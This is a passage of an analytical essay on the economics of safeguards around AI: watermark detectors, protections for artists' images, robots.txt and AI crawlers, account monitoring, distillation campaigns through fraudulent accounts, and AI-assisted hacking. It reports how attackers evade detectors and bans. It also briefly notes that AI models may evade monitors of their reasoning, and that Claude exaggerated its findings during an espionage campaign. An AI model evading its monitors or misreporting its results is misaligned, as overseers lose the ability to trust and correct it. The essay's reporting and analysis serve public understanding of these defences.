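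OpenAI also attaches metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Metadata can hold more information than a watermark, including which model made the picture and when, but it is often lost in a screenshot and is trivial to remove deliberately. In August 2026, Google made the visible mark on its pictures optional. When a user leaves it off and the metadata is lost, the invisible mark is the only label left.

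Wider use may also make attacks easier. Gowal and colleagues warn that a partner company that applies the watermark itself can see each image before and after marking. If Google releases several related versions of the watermark through different partners, an attacker may be able to practise on one to defeat another. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### A detector that anyone can use

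Until October 2026, only selected testers could use Google's dedicated detector site, although people could check for Google's own marks in the Gemini app. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that the site was open to everyone. The site covers marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Google, people were already making a million verification requests a day.

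A newspaper can use the detector to check a suspicious photograph, but the person sending the photograph can also use it beforehand to check whether the watermark is gone. An attacker without a detector has to guess, and may publish a picture that still carries the mark.

Uncertainty had also been hindering people who sell removal tools. After Anthropic announced an invisible watermark for Claude's text in August 2026, sellers and hobbyists released removal tools within days, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026). One project received more than 4,500 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. Many of the tools only stripped metadata or hidden characters, which is much easier than removing a watermark in the choice of words. Buyers couldn't tell which tools worked because Anthropic had not released a detector. By contrast,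 anyone who pays for a tool to remove SynthID from images can now test it in a minute.

Google has tried to limit this. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks. Rijo reports that the site also has daily limits and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. The Gemini app's limit is about ten images a day. At that rate, an attacker with one account would take about 80 days to make 800 queries, the number Nasr and colleagues allowed for their search attack.

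These limits hinder attackers who learn from the detector's results. They do little against an attack like MarkNull, which needs no results while it runs and only one check at the end. The limits also vary by company. OpenAI offers its check through an API, so developers can automate it, though it detects only OpenAI's marks. For video and audio, Google's site shows which segments carry the mark, so an attacker can see which ones to keep altering.

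*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) is an early attempt to design a watermark that resists removal by attackers who can query the detector. Its method embeds the watermark during image generation, so Google could not simply add the method to SynthID.

A clean result can also mislead the public. The site warns that such a result doesn't entirely rule out AI, because the picture may come from another company's model or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. But Google's help page for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, first tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. Only further down does it say that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat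 autentyczności* (2026) argues that the detector gives malicious people a certificate of authenticity. That overstates the problem for readers who understand the warning, but many people will see only the result.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

Watermarks have also become a way for companies to comply with the law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect them as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The marking must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

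Smaller companies may depend on the watermark that a model's developer applies. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game asks whether Gemini's text is watermarked. The post cites European Commission guidelines that let a company rely on the model provider's marking. If someone defeats that watermark, every product that relies on it is affected.

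California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same day, after the legislature postponed it from January. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to make it permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. They must also let users add a visible label. Large online platforms will have their own duties from January 2027, including not knowingly stripping this information from uploads.

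The California law also requires each provider to offer a free public detection tool, even though such a tool helps attackers. Providers may restrict access in response to demonstrable security risks. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) expects that companies will eventually have to offer free checks in the EU too.

Neither law's marking duty applies to a private person who removes a mark. Both laws also leave room for argument about what is technically feasible. A regulator could cite SynthID's 99.98% detection rate after ordinary edits as proof that robust marking exists, while a company could cite MarkNull as proof that no invisible mark is secure.

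### Protection for artists that cannot be upgraded

Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, also hide small changes in pictures, but artists use them to hinder AI training. Glaze, released in 2023, alters a painting so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations and might draw a cat when asked for a dog.

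Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (ICLR 2025). The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who also helped break the twelve language-model defences. They processed protected artworks with simple, mostly off-the-shelf techniques, trained image models on them, and asked people to judge the imitations. All three protections failed, and defeating them took little skill and no special access to the tools.

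Nightshade also failed against LightShed, which Hanna Foerster, Sasha Behrouzi and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025. LightShed recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed enough of the alteration to make them usable for training again. It also worked on Glaze and other tools that it had not been trained on. Because Nightshade is free to download, anyone can run it on their own pictures and keep both the original and altered versions. Any tool that artists can run at home almost unavoidably lets attackers make such pairs, which Google's threat model lists as a serious advantage.

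Hönig and colleagues point out that better engineering won't solve one problem, which is that the artist has to publish first and the imitator can save the picture and wait for better methods. A painting protected in 2023 had to withstand the methods of 2025, and will have to withstand later ones for as long as its style is worth copying. Glaze's developers warn that it is not a permanent solution, because future techniques could expose art it had protected.

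Google is in a slightly better position than the developers of Glaze and Nightshade because it can keep improving its detector. It cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation, and Gowal and colleagues note that flaws in a released encoder are difficult to correct. But a better detector may find fainter traces of an old mark or recognise the damage that a removal tool leaves. Glaze and Nightshade have no detector. Their developers can release stronger versions, and artists can replace the pictures on their own websites, but copies that other people saved keep the protection they had when they were downloaded.

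## The robots.txt file and AI crawlers

An artist who doesn't want AI companies to train on a painting can also ask them not to collect it, usually through robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. AI companies and search engines gather pages with crawlers, programs that request one page after another. The file doesn't block access, so a crawler that ignores it can still collect the pages it was asked to skip.

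### A request that search engines honoured

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming a website he ran. Illyes writes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that other webmasters contributed, search engines adopted the idea, and it worked as an informal standard for over 20 years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It defined the file's language precisely and added instructions for handling errors and storing copies of the file.

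An owner who wants to keep GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, off an entire site writes two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second gives the path it should avoid. A single slash means every page, and an asterisk instead of a name means all crawlers. A compliant crawler downloads the file first, looks for rules under its own name and skips the paths they list. The site can identify a crawler by name only from the user agent, a label the crawler sends with each request. An operator can make a crawler hard to distinguish from a human reader by sending the label of an ordinary web browser.

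In Herley's inequality, the attacker's cost protects most safeguards, but ignoring robots.txt takes no money or effort. Search engines mostly complied because they had little to gain by ignoring it. Most sites wanted to be found because crawling brought them readers, and search engines could manage without the few that didn't. In the second quarter of 2024, every 100 requests from Google's crawler led to 454 human visits, according to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025). An operator that ignored the file would also have damaged its reputation with the sites it depended on.

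Site owners had their own reasons to keep the arrangement going. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recalls that some publishers wanted to keep their stories out of Google News because they expected readers to come to them directly, but readers didn't.

### How AI changed the bargain

A company that trains a model on an article benefits from the text even if it never sends the publisher a reader. When an assistant fetches the article to answer a question, its user may have no reason to visit the site. TollBit found that AI applications supplied about 0.1% of referrals to its publishers in the second quarter of 2025, and that Google sent 831 visitors for every one from an AI application. Google was also sending fewer visits per crawl request than before, at 312 for every 100 requests.

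Meanwhile, AI traffic grew from one visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025, by TollBit's count, to one for every 31 by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday. Much of the growth came from AI systems fetching pages to answer users' questions. This fetching rose by around 33% between the second and fourth quarters, while crawling for training fell by around 15%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

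Site owners responded by writing more rules. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites that supply widely used training datasets. According to the summary of its results in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot by July 2025. That count includes any mention of the crawler, so some of the rules may grant access.

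How common such restrictions look depends on which sites one counts. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of popular sites refuse AI crawlers by name and a further 27.2% refuse all crawlers. Zyte sells web scraping, so its customers have an interest in what sites refuse. News organisations ban AI crawlers by name far more often. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked refuse CCBot, which collects pages for the Common Crawl archive.

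### How often crawlers ignore the file

The most quoted figures on compliance come from TollBit. The company monitors bots for publishers, charges bot operators for access and arranges licences with AI companies, so it gains customers when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work. It compares each site's rules with the requests AI bots make. By its count, 3.3% of AI bot requests were for disallowed pages in the fourth quarter of 2024, and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar reports that the figure was about 30% at the end of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

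TollBit's latest figure is that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures are shares of requests, not agents, so the latest one does not show that compliance improved. PPC Land (2026) reports that ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

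Newer agents have fewer recorded violations, partly because fewer site owners have written rules for them. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data refuse Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that an agent cannot break a rule nobody has written, so a low count may mean that an agent is little known rather than well behaved.

The count can be too high or too low. Some scrapers use a well-known crawler's name, which makes its operator look worse than it is, and scrapers posing as human readers are not counted. Researchers without TollBit's commercial interest have found more mixed results. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes an experiment in which researchers set up their own servers with controlled robots.txt files and recorded which self-declared bots obeyed. Compliance varied by type of bot. *Is Misinformation More Open?*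 (2025) reviews one study that found moderate compliance by AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

Even TollBit's data suggest that robots.txt still keeps some crawlers away. In the second quarter of 2025, only 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, compared with 52.5% of its US sites, and the Asia-Pacific sites received over three times as many AI requests. TollBit thinks the difference in rules is probably one reason. Fox likewise concludes that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most fetchers acting on a user's request ignore it.

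A more recent statistic sounds damning but isn't. ScalePost, a company that tracks how AI systems use publishers' sites, counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. ScalePost tracked a little over 50 publisher properties, so the crawlers requested the file on each property about this many times a day:

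(1,000,000,000 × 0.0015) ÷ (50 × 30) = 1,000

A crawler doesn't need to download robots.txt again before fetching each page, so a thousand downloads a day should be enough for four companies, even if each runs several crawlers and a property spans several sites. The figure doesn't measure whether the crawlers followed the file's rules.

### The dispute over fetches for a user

OpenAI does not agree that all the visits TollBit counts as violations break a rule. It says in its documentation that ChatGPT-User visits a page because a person asked a question, and that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to such visits. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, and Google says in its documentation that fetchers acting for a user generally ignore the file. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

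The argument for exempting AI assistants from robots.txt when they look up a page for someone is that the person could open the same page in a browser, which never checks the file. Koster was also originally responding to crawlers that flooded a site with requests, not to someone looking up one page. But an assistant can take the information without the person seeing the page's advertisements or having a chance to subscribe, and the publisher still pays to serve the page. Assistants answering millions of separate questions can also produce as much traffic as a crawler.

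TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the crawler operator's documentation says. So TollBit and an operator can agree on what the server logs show and still disagree about whether anyone broke a rule, much as Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether Amazon had broken Fable 5's filters.

The timing weakens OpenAI's defence a little. On 9 December 2025, about three weeks before the end of the quarter in which TollBit recorded the 42% rate, OpenAI removed the language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt. Publishers who had relied on that language had reason to feel misled. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, compared TollBit's data with OpenAI's current documentation. A site that refuses both ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a navigational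 link, because OpenAI honours the refusal of its search crawler, but ChatGPT-User may still visit the site.

### Blocking and payment

A site can refuse to send a page to any crawler whose name is on the owner's list, and return an error message instead. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots this way rose 336% over the year to mid-2025. Unlike a line in robots.txt, a block forces an operator who wants the page to find a way past it.

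Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells blocking tools, has made barriers easier to set up. More than 20% of web domains use its network. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains have blocked training crawlers and agents acting for users from pages with advertisements. Search crawlers can still enter, but Google, Apple and Microsoft each have a crawler for both search and training, and blocking training now blocks those crawlers too. Fox advises site owners who want to stay in search results to choose Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting instead.

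These barriers give operators a reason to disguise their crawlers, because crawlers that identify themselves accurately are the easiest to block. TollBit describes scraping services, including Zyte, that control real browsers, imitate human behaviour and solve the puzzles sites use to detect bots. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to fetch pages from the user's computer and identify itself as Chrome, so its requests look like any other reader's. Publishers who relied on robots.txt must now find out for the first time how well they can detect such visitors.

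Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a publisher's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who refused AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. If AI applications supply only about 0.1% of referrals, as TollBit found, losing those referrals cannot explain a drop of that size, so the cause remains unclear.

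Payment schemes depend on barriers, since few companies will pay for pages they can take for free. TollBit redirects bots to a paywall, and Cloudflare has moved from charging AI companies for each crawl towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* argues that control over access created the scarcity that made a market possible. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the economics are sound. Licences can also bring publishers traffic as well as fees. TollBit found that ChatGPT users were markedly more likely to click through to publishers with an OpenAI licence.

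### New signals and legal duties

Other efforts aim to make the request clearer. An owner who wants no AI training currently has to name each company's crawler, and a new crawler may collect pages before the owner hears of it. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the IETF for a single entry that covers them all:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

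The entry uses the old format so that existing software can read it, although no crawler has that name. Anthropic has begun to support it, OpenAI plans to in the coming months, and Google plans to in 2027. Microsoft also backs the proposal, but Meta has not committed to it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls this a "voluntary effort".

The proposal has no official status at the IETF, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) says that support from the largest companies may make it a standard in practice. An IETF group has spent nearly two years on a fuller scheme. Its members have made progress on defining "AI training" and "search" but still disagree about live uses such as fetching a page to answer a question. Kelley's entry covers only training, although Google will also apply it to pages that Gemini consults for its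 answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, calls the entry "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A company's own crawler could therefore obey the entry while the company trains on the same article from another source.

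Legal penalties can discourage companies from ignoring a site's request, so compliance doesn't depend on goodwill alone, but they don't physically stop anyone. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respecting preferences that sites express in machine-readable form. By June 2026, Britain's competition authority had gone further and legally required Google to offer publishers AI opt-out controls, PPC Land reports.

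American law has given robots.txt less support. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by ignoring the file. The judge reasoned that robots.txt doesn't control access to a page, just as a sign asking people to keep off the grass doesn't control access to a lawn. The ruling did not decide whether copying the articles infringed copyright. A publisher who sues for infringement still has to show who took the pages, which is difficult when the crawler identified itself as a browser.

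## Usage policies and account monitoring

An AI company's usage policy, like a website's robots.txt file, works only on those who choose to follow it. A website owner often can't tell who ignored the file, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch the accounts that send requests and close them. To stop people who don't follow the policy, the company needs a monitor that can catch those who know the rules and try to break them unnoticed. How well the monitor works depends on how hard they try to evade it. The same is true of monitors that read an AI model's reasoning, which the model itself may try to evade.

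### From sign-up to ban

Customers accept the company's terms when they open an account. This doesn't stop anyone from breaking the terms, but it gives the company grounds for closing the account later. Some terms restrict who can be a customer. For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

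Enforcing a term like that requires checks on identity or location. Anthropic says in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that it can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of illicit resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

Automated review covers what customers do after they get access. Classifiers screen requests and can block them immediately, while other software looks for patterns across accounts, because some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic gives the example of a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. An attack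 that needs many attempts, such as the automated one on Anthropic's filters, is also easier to detect from an account's history.

Human investigators take over the serious cases and try to work out who controls the accounts. They ban the accounts and may warn victims, the authorities and other AI companies. The offender loses an account, which may be a small loss. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer service. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days.

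### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The economics Herley describes do little to deter intelligence services. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

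The group was detected because it kept the attack going. At the attack's peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, which no human hacker could do. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

A monitor that reacts to sustained activity can only act after some activity has happened. In one example from the report, Claude took between one and four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, with two to ten minutes of human attention. A monitor that takes a day to react could end such a campaign but would act too late to prevent the first break-in. Closing the accounts doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams. Long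 delays occur in practice. In a case from the September 2026 report, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen credentials that didn't work, so the group's operators had to check its results. Nobody had planned this protection, and it will presumably shrink as models become more reliable.

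Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis, suggests why Anthropic needed new signals. The paper gave risk scores out of 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 scored 100, but it had used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk offenders each used, so a monitor that ranked accounts by the number of techniques would have placed it well below the top. It differed from those offenders because its software let Claude chain the techniques together without waiting for instructions.

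Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The espionage report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could search for in their own records. The National (2026) quotes an X user who made a similar complaint about the September 2026 report: "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint fits the espionage report better, because the September report lists domains and network addresses for some of its cases. For one case, it also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report that describes the same method of theft.

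### Copying Claude through false accounts

Companies can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. AI developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can use it to acquire abilities that would have taken far more time and money to develop. Such a competitor therefore stands to make a large and immediate commercial gain, unlike most potential attackers of AI safeguards.

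On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average account had therefore made

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

A busy programmer might send Claude that many requests in a few weeks, but the pattern across accounts stood out. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times and targeted the same few skills. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans.

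Anthropic did not say how long any of the three campaigns lasted. It caught MiniMax's while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's campaign may have lasted much longer. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA date its copying to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, although the earliest copying may have involved other companies' models.

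After the discovery, Anthropic built classifiers to detect copying, shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on the types of account that offenders had exploited most: educational, security-research and start-up accounts. Just Security reports that Anthropic had been banning accounts all along, but that new ones replaced them within hours.

Anthropic then recorded far more copying. The table compares its February and September reports. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the count covers all of May, June and July.

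| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
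| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also used some of the September traffic to answer their own customers' requests, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company. Anthropic believes one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

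Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, because a summary is less useful for training another model than the full reasoning. The summaries reduce the attacker's gain in Herley's inequality, so they give some protection even against accounts that Anthropic never finds.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5 but found that the filters spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another US company because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it fits the preference for easy flaws that Allodi and colleagues found.

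### China's reply and Anthropic's interests

The Chinese government responded in September 2026, after the three US agencies named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the claims unfounded accusations and smears. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese firms.

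Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusation in a long-running debate about where standard practice turns into fraud, and Anthropic's answer rests on the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the secrecy. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not address any of these. The ministry also called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, but Xinhua reported no specific rebuttal of the account records.

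Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, since it competes with the accused companies. In its February post, it argued that the copying strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It said it was publishing the post to make the evidence available to everyone, but it described the account data without showing any of it. The US advisory is not fully independent confirmation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation behind it, according to Caixin Global (2026). I find it hard to believe that Anthropic invented millions of exchanges, but it is harder to tell which company ordered them, and only Anthropic and its partners have seen the full evidence.

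### OpenAI's and Google's reports

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same suspicious pattern. These users averaged four prompts each over the two days, so hardly any of the accounts would have looked unusual on its own. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the operation had lasted about four weeks and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

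OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed a bug that had exposed its models' protected reasoning, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but cited no technical evidence. When CyberScoop asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". It is also unclear whether OpenAI noticed the July activity as it began or found it later in its records. If it noticed straight away, it took weeks to respond.

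Many of OpenAI's other cases involve propaganda. In October 2026 it banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the published work. Banning the operators from ChatGPT does not close the centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that offenders seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each company sees only part of an operation.

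In February, Google (2026) described the copying of its Gemini models in less alarming terms, saying that it had seen frequent attempts by private-sector entities "all over the world" and had disabled accounts. TechInformed reports that one cluster contained more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic's figure for Claude is over a hundred times larger, but it covers three whole campaigns rather than one cluster, so the two figures can't be used to compare the number of copiers.

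The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Anthropic similarly wrote in September that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

### What a count of bans leaves out

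All these reports describe people the companies caught. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study are only some of the accounts that were caught, because the researchers chose ones with enough detail to analyse.

Suppose that a company bans 100 accounts for misuse, that every ban is correct, and that its monitor catches a fraction c of all the accounts that deserve one. The total number of misusing accounts is then

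N = 100 ÷ c

Suppose a company reports that it banned 100 accounts that broke its usage policy. If its monitor catches 90% of such accounts, there were about 111, and 11 escaped. If it catches 5%, there were 2,000, and 1,900 escaped. The company would publish the same figure in both cases, and it might not know which case it was in.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the company improves its catch rate from 5% to 10% while the amount of misuse stays the same, its bans double to 200 and misuse appears to have doubled. Guru and colleagues found that the share of offenders at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic recorded 80 times as many exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude in two weeks of July as in the whole February report. This may be because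 DeepSeek copied far more or because Anthropic became far better at detecting it.

A company can estimate its catch rate if it has two separate ways of finding offenders. Suppose its monitor found 60 of the 100 accounts, tips from other companies led to 50, and 10 appeared on both lists. The monitor had found 10 of the 50 accounts in the tips, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all offenders, there are 300 in total, and the two methods together caught a third of them. This probably overstates the catch rate, because an offender who hides well from the monitor is likely to hide well from other companies too.

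The company could also ask testers to misuse a known number of accounts and see how many the monitor finds. This test measures the catch rate only for people who behave like the testers, and a foreign intelligence service may be much better at hiding its misuse.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no requests from these users and has no accounts to close, so it can't catch or count offenders through monitoring. A cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but they can leave and run a private copy.

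Only the licence then restricts how people use the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, helping to develop weapons. Other licences have no such rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use the model for any purpose. A large company will usually obey a licence to protect its reputation and avoid a lawsuit, but a criminal running the model at home has little reason to do so. Unless the criminal leaves some public trace, the developer won't learn that anyone broke the terms.

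Copying can also move abilities from a monitored model to one that nobody can monitor. Moonshot, for example, releases its Kimi models openly. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if few of the answers concern those subjects. It also found that the stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic can close the accounts used to collect the answers, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

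## Software and cryptography that few had examined

Someone who has downloaded a model can use it to search other people's software for security flaws, and the model's developer will never see the requests. Until recently, few people had the skill to do this work, and they mostly went after the most valuable targets. A lot of other software had a clean record because hardly anyone competent had looked at it.

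### A shortage of experts

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas Ptacek argues that ordinary software has been protected partly by good engineering and partly by "a scarcity of elite attention". Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, recalls top attackers learning in minute detail how programs draw fonts, a dull subject that helped them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. They had no comparable reason to study routers, printers or hospital databases. A criminal who broke into one of those could demand a ransom, but a reliable attack on Chrome was worth more. Ptacek thinks every IT department in North America has factored this lack of attention into its view of risk.

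Ptacek argues that AI agents suit this work because models have already learned the documented kinds of flaw, along with vast amounts of code. An agent can also test whether an attack works, and it doesn't get bored. His main evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, whose team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and confirm 500 serious flaws. Carlini needed only a short script around the model, with no specialised tools. Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing targets carefully and aim at everything.

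### What an obscure program is worth

Carlini had already worked on the economics. In May 2025 Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, valued an attack with a deliberately simple formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of users affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

This is close to Herley's condition for a profitable attack, with the gain split into two factors. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, because the attacker has to understand the code however few people use it. Suppose that each affected user is worth $0.50, and that an exploit costs $1,000,000 for the popular program and $20,000 for the obscure one. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

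10,000,000 × $0.50 − $1,000,000 = $4,000,000

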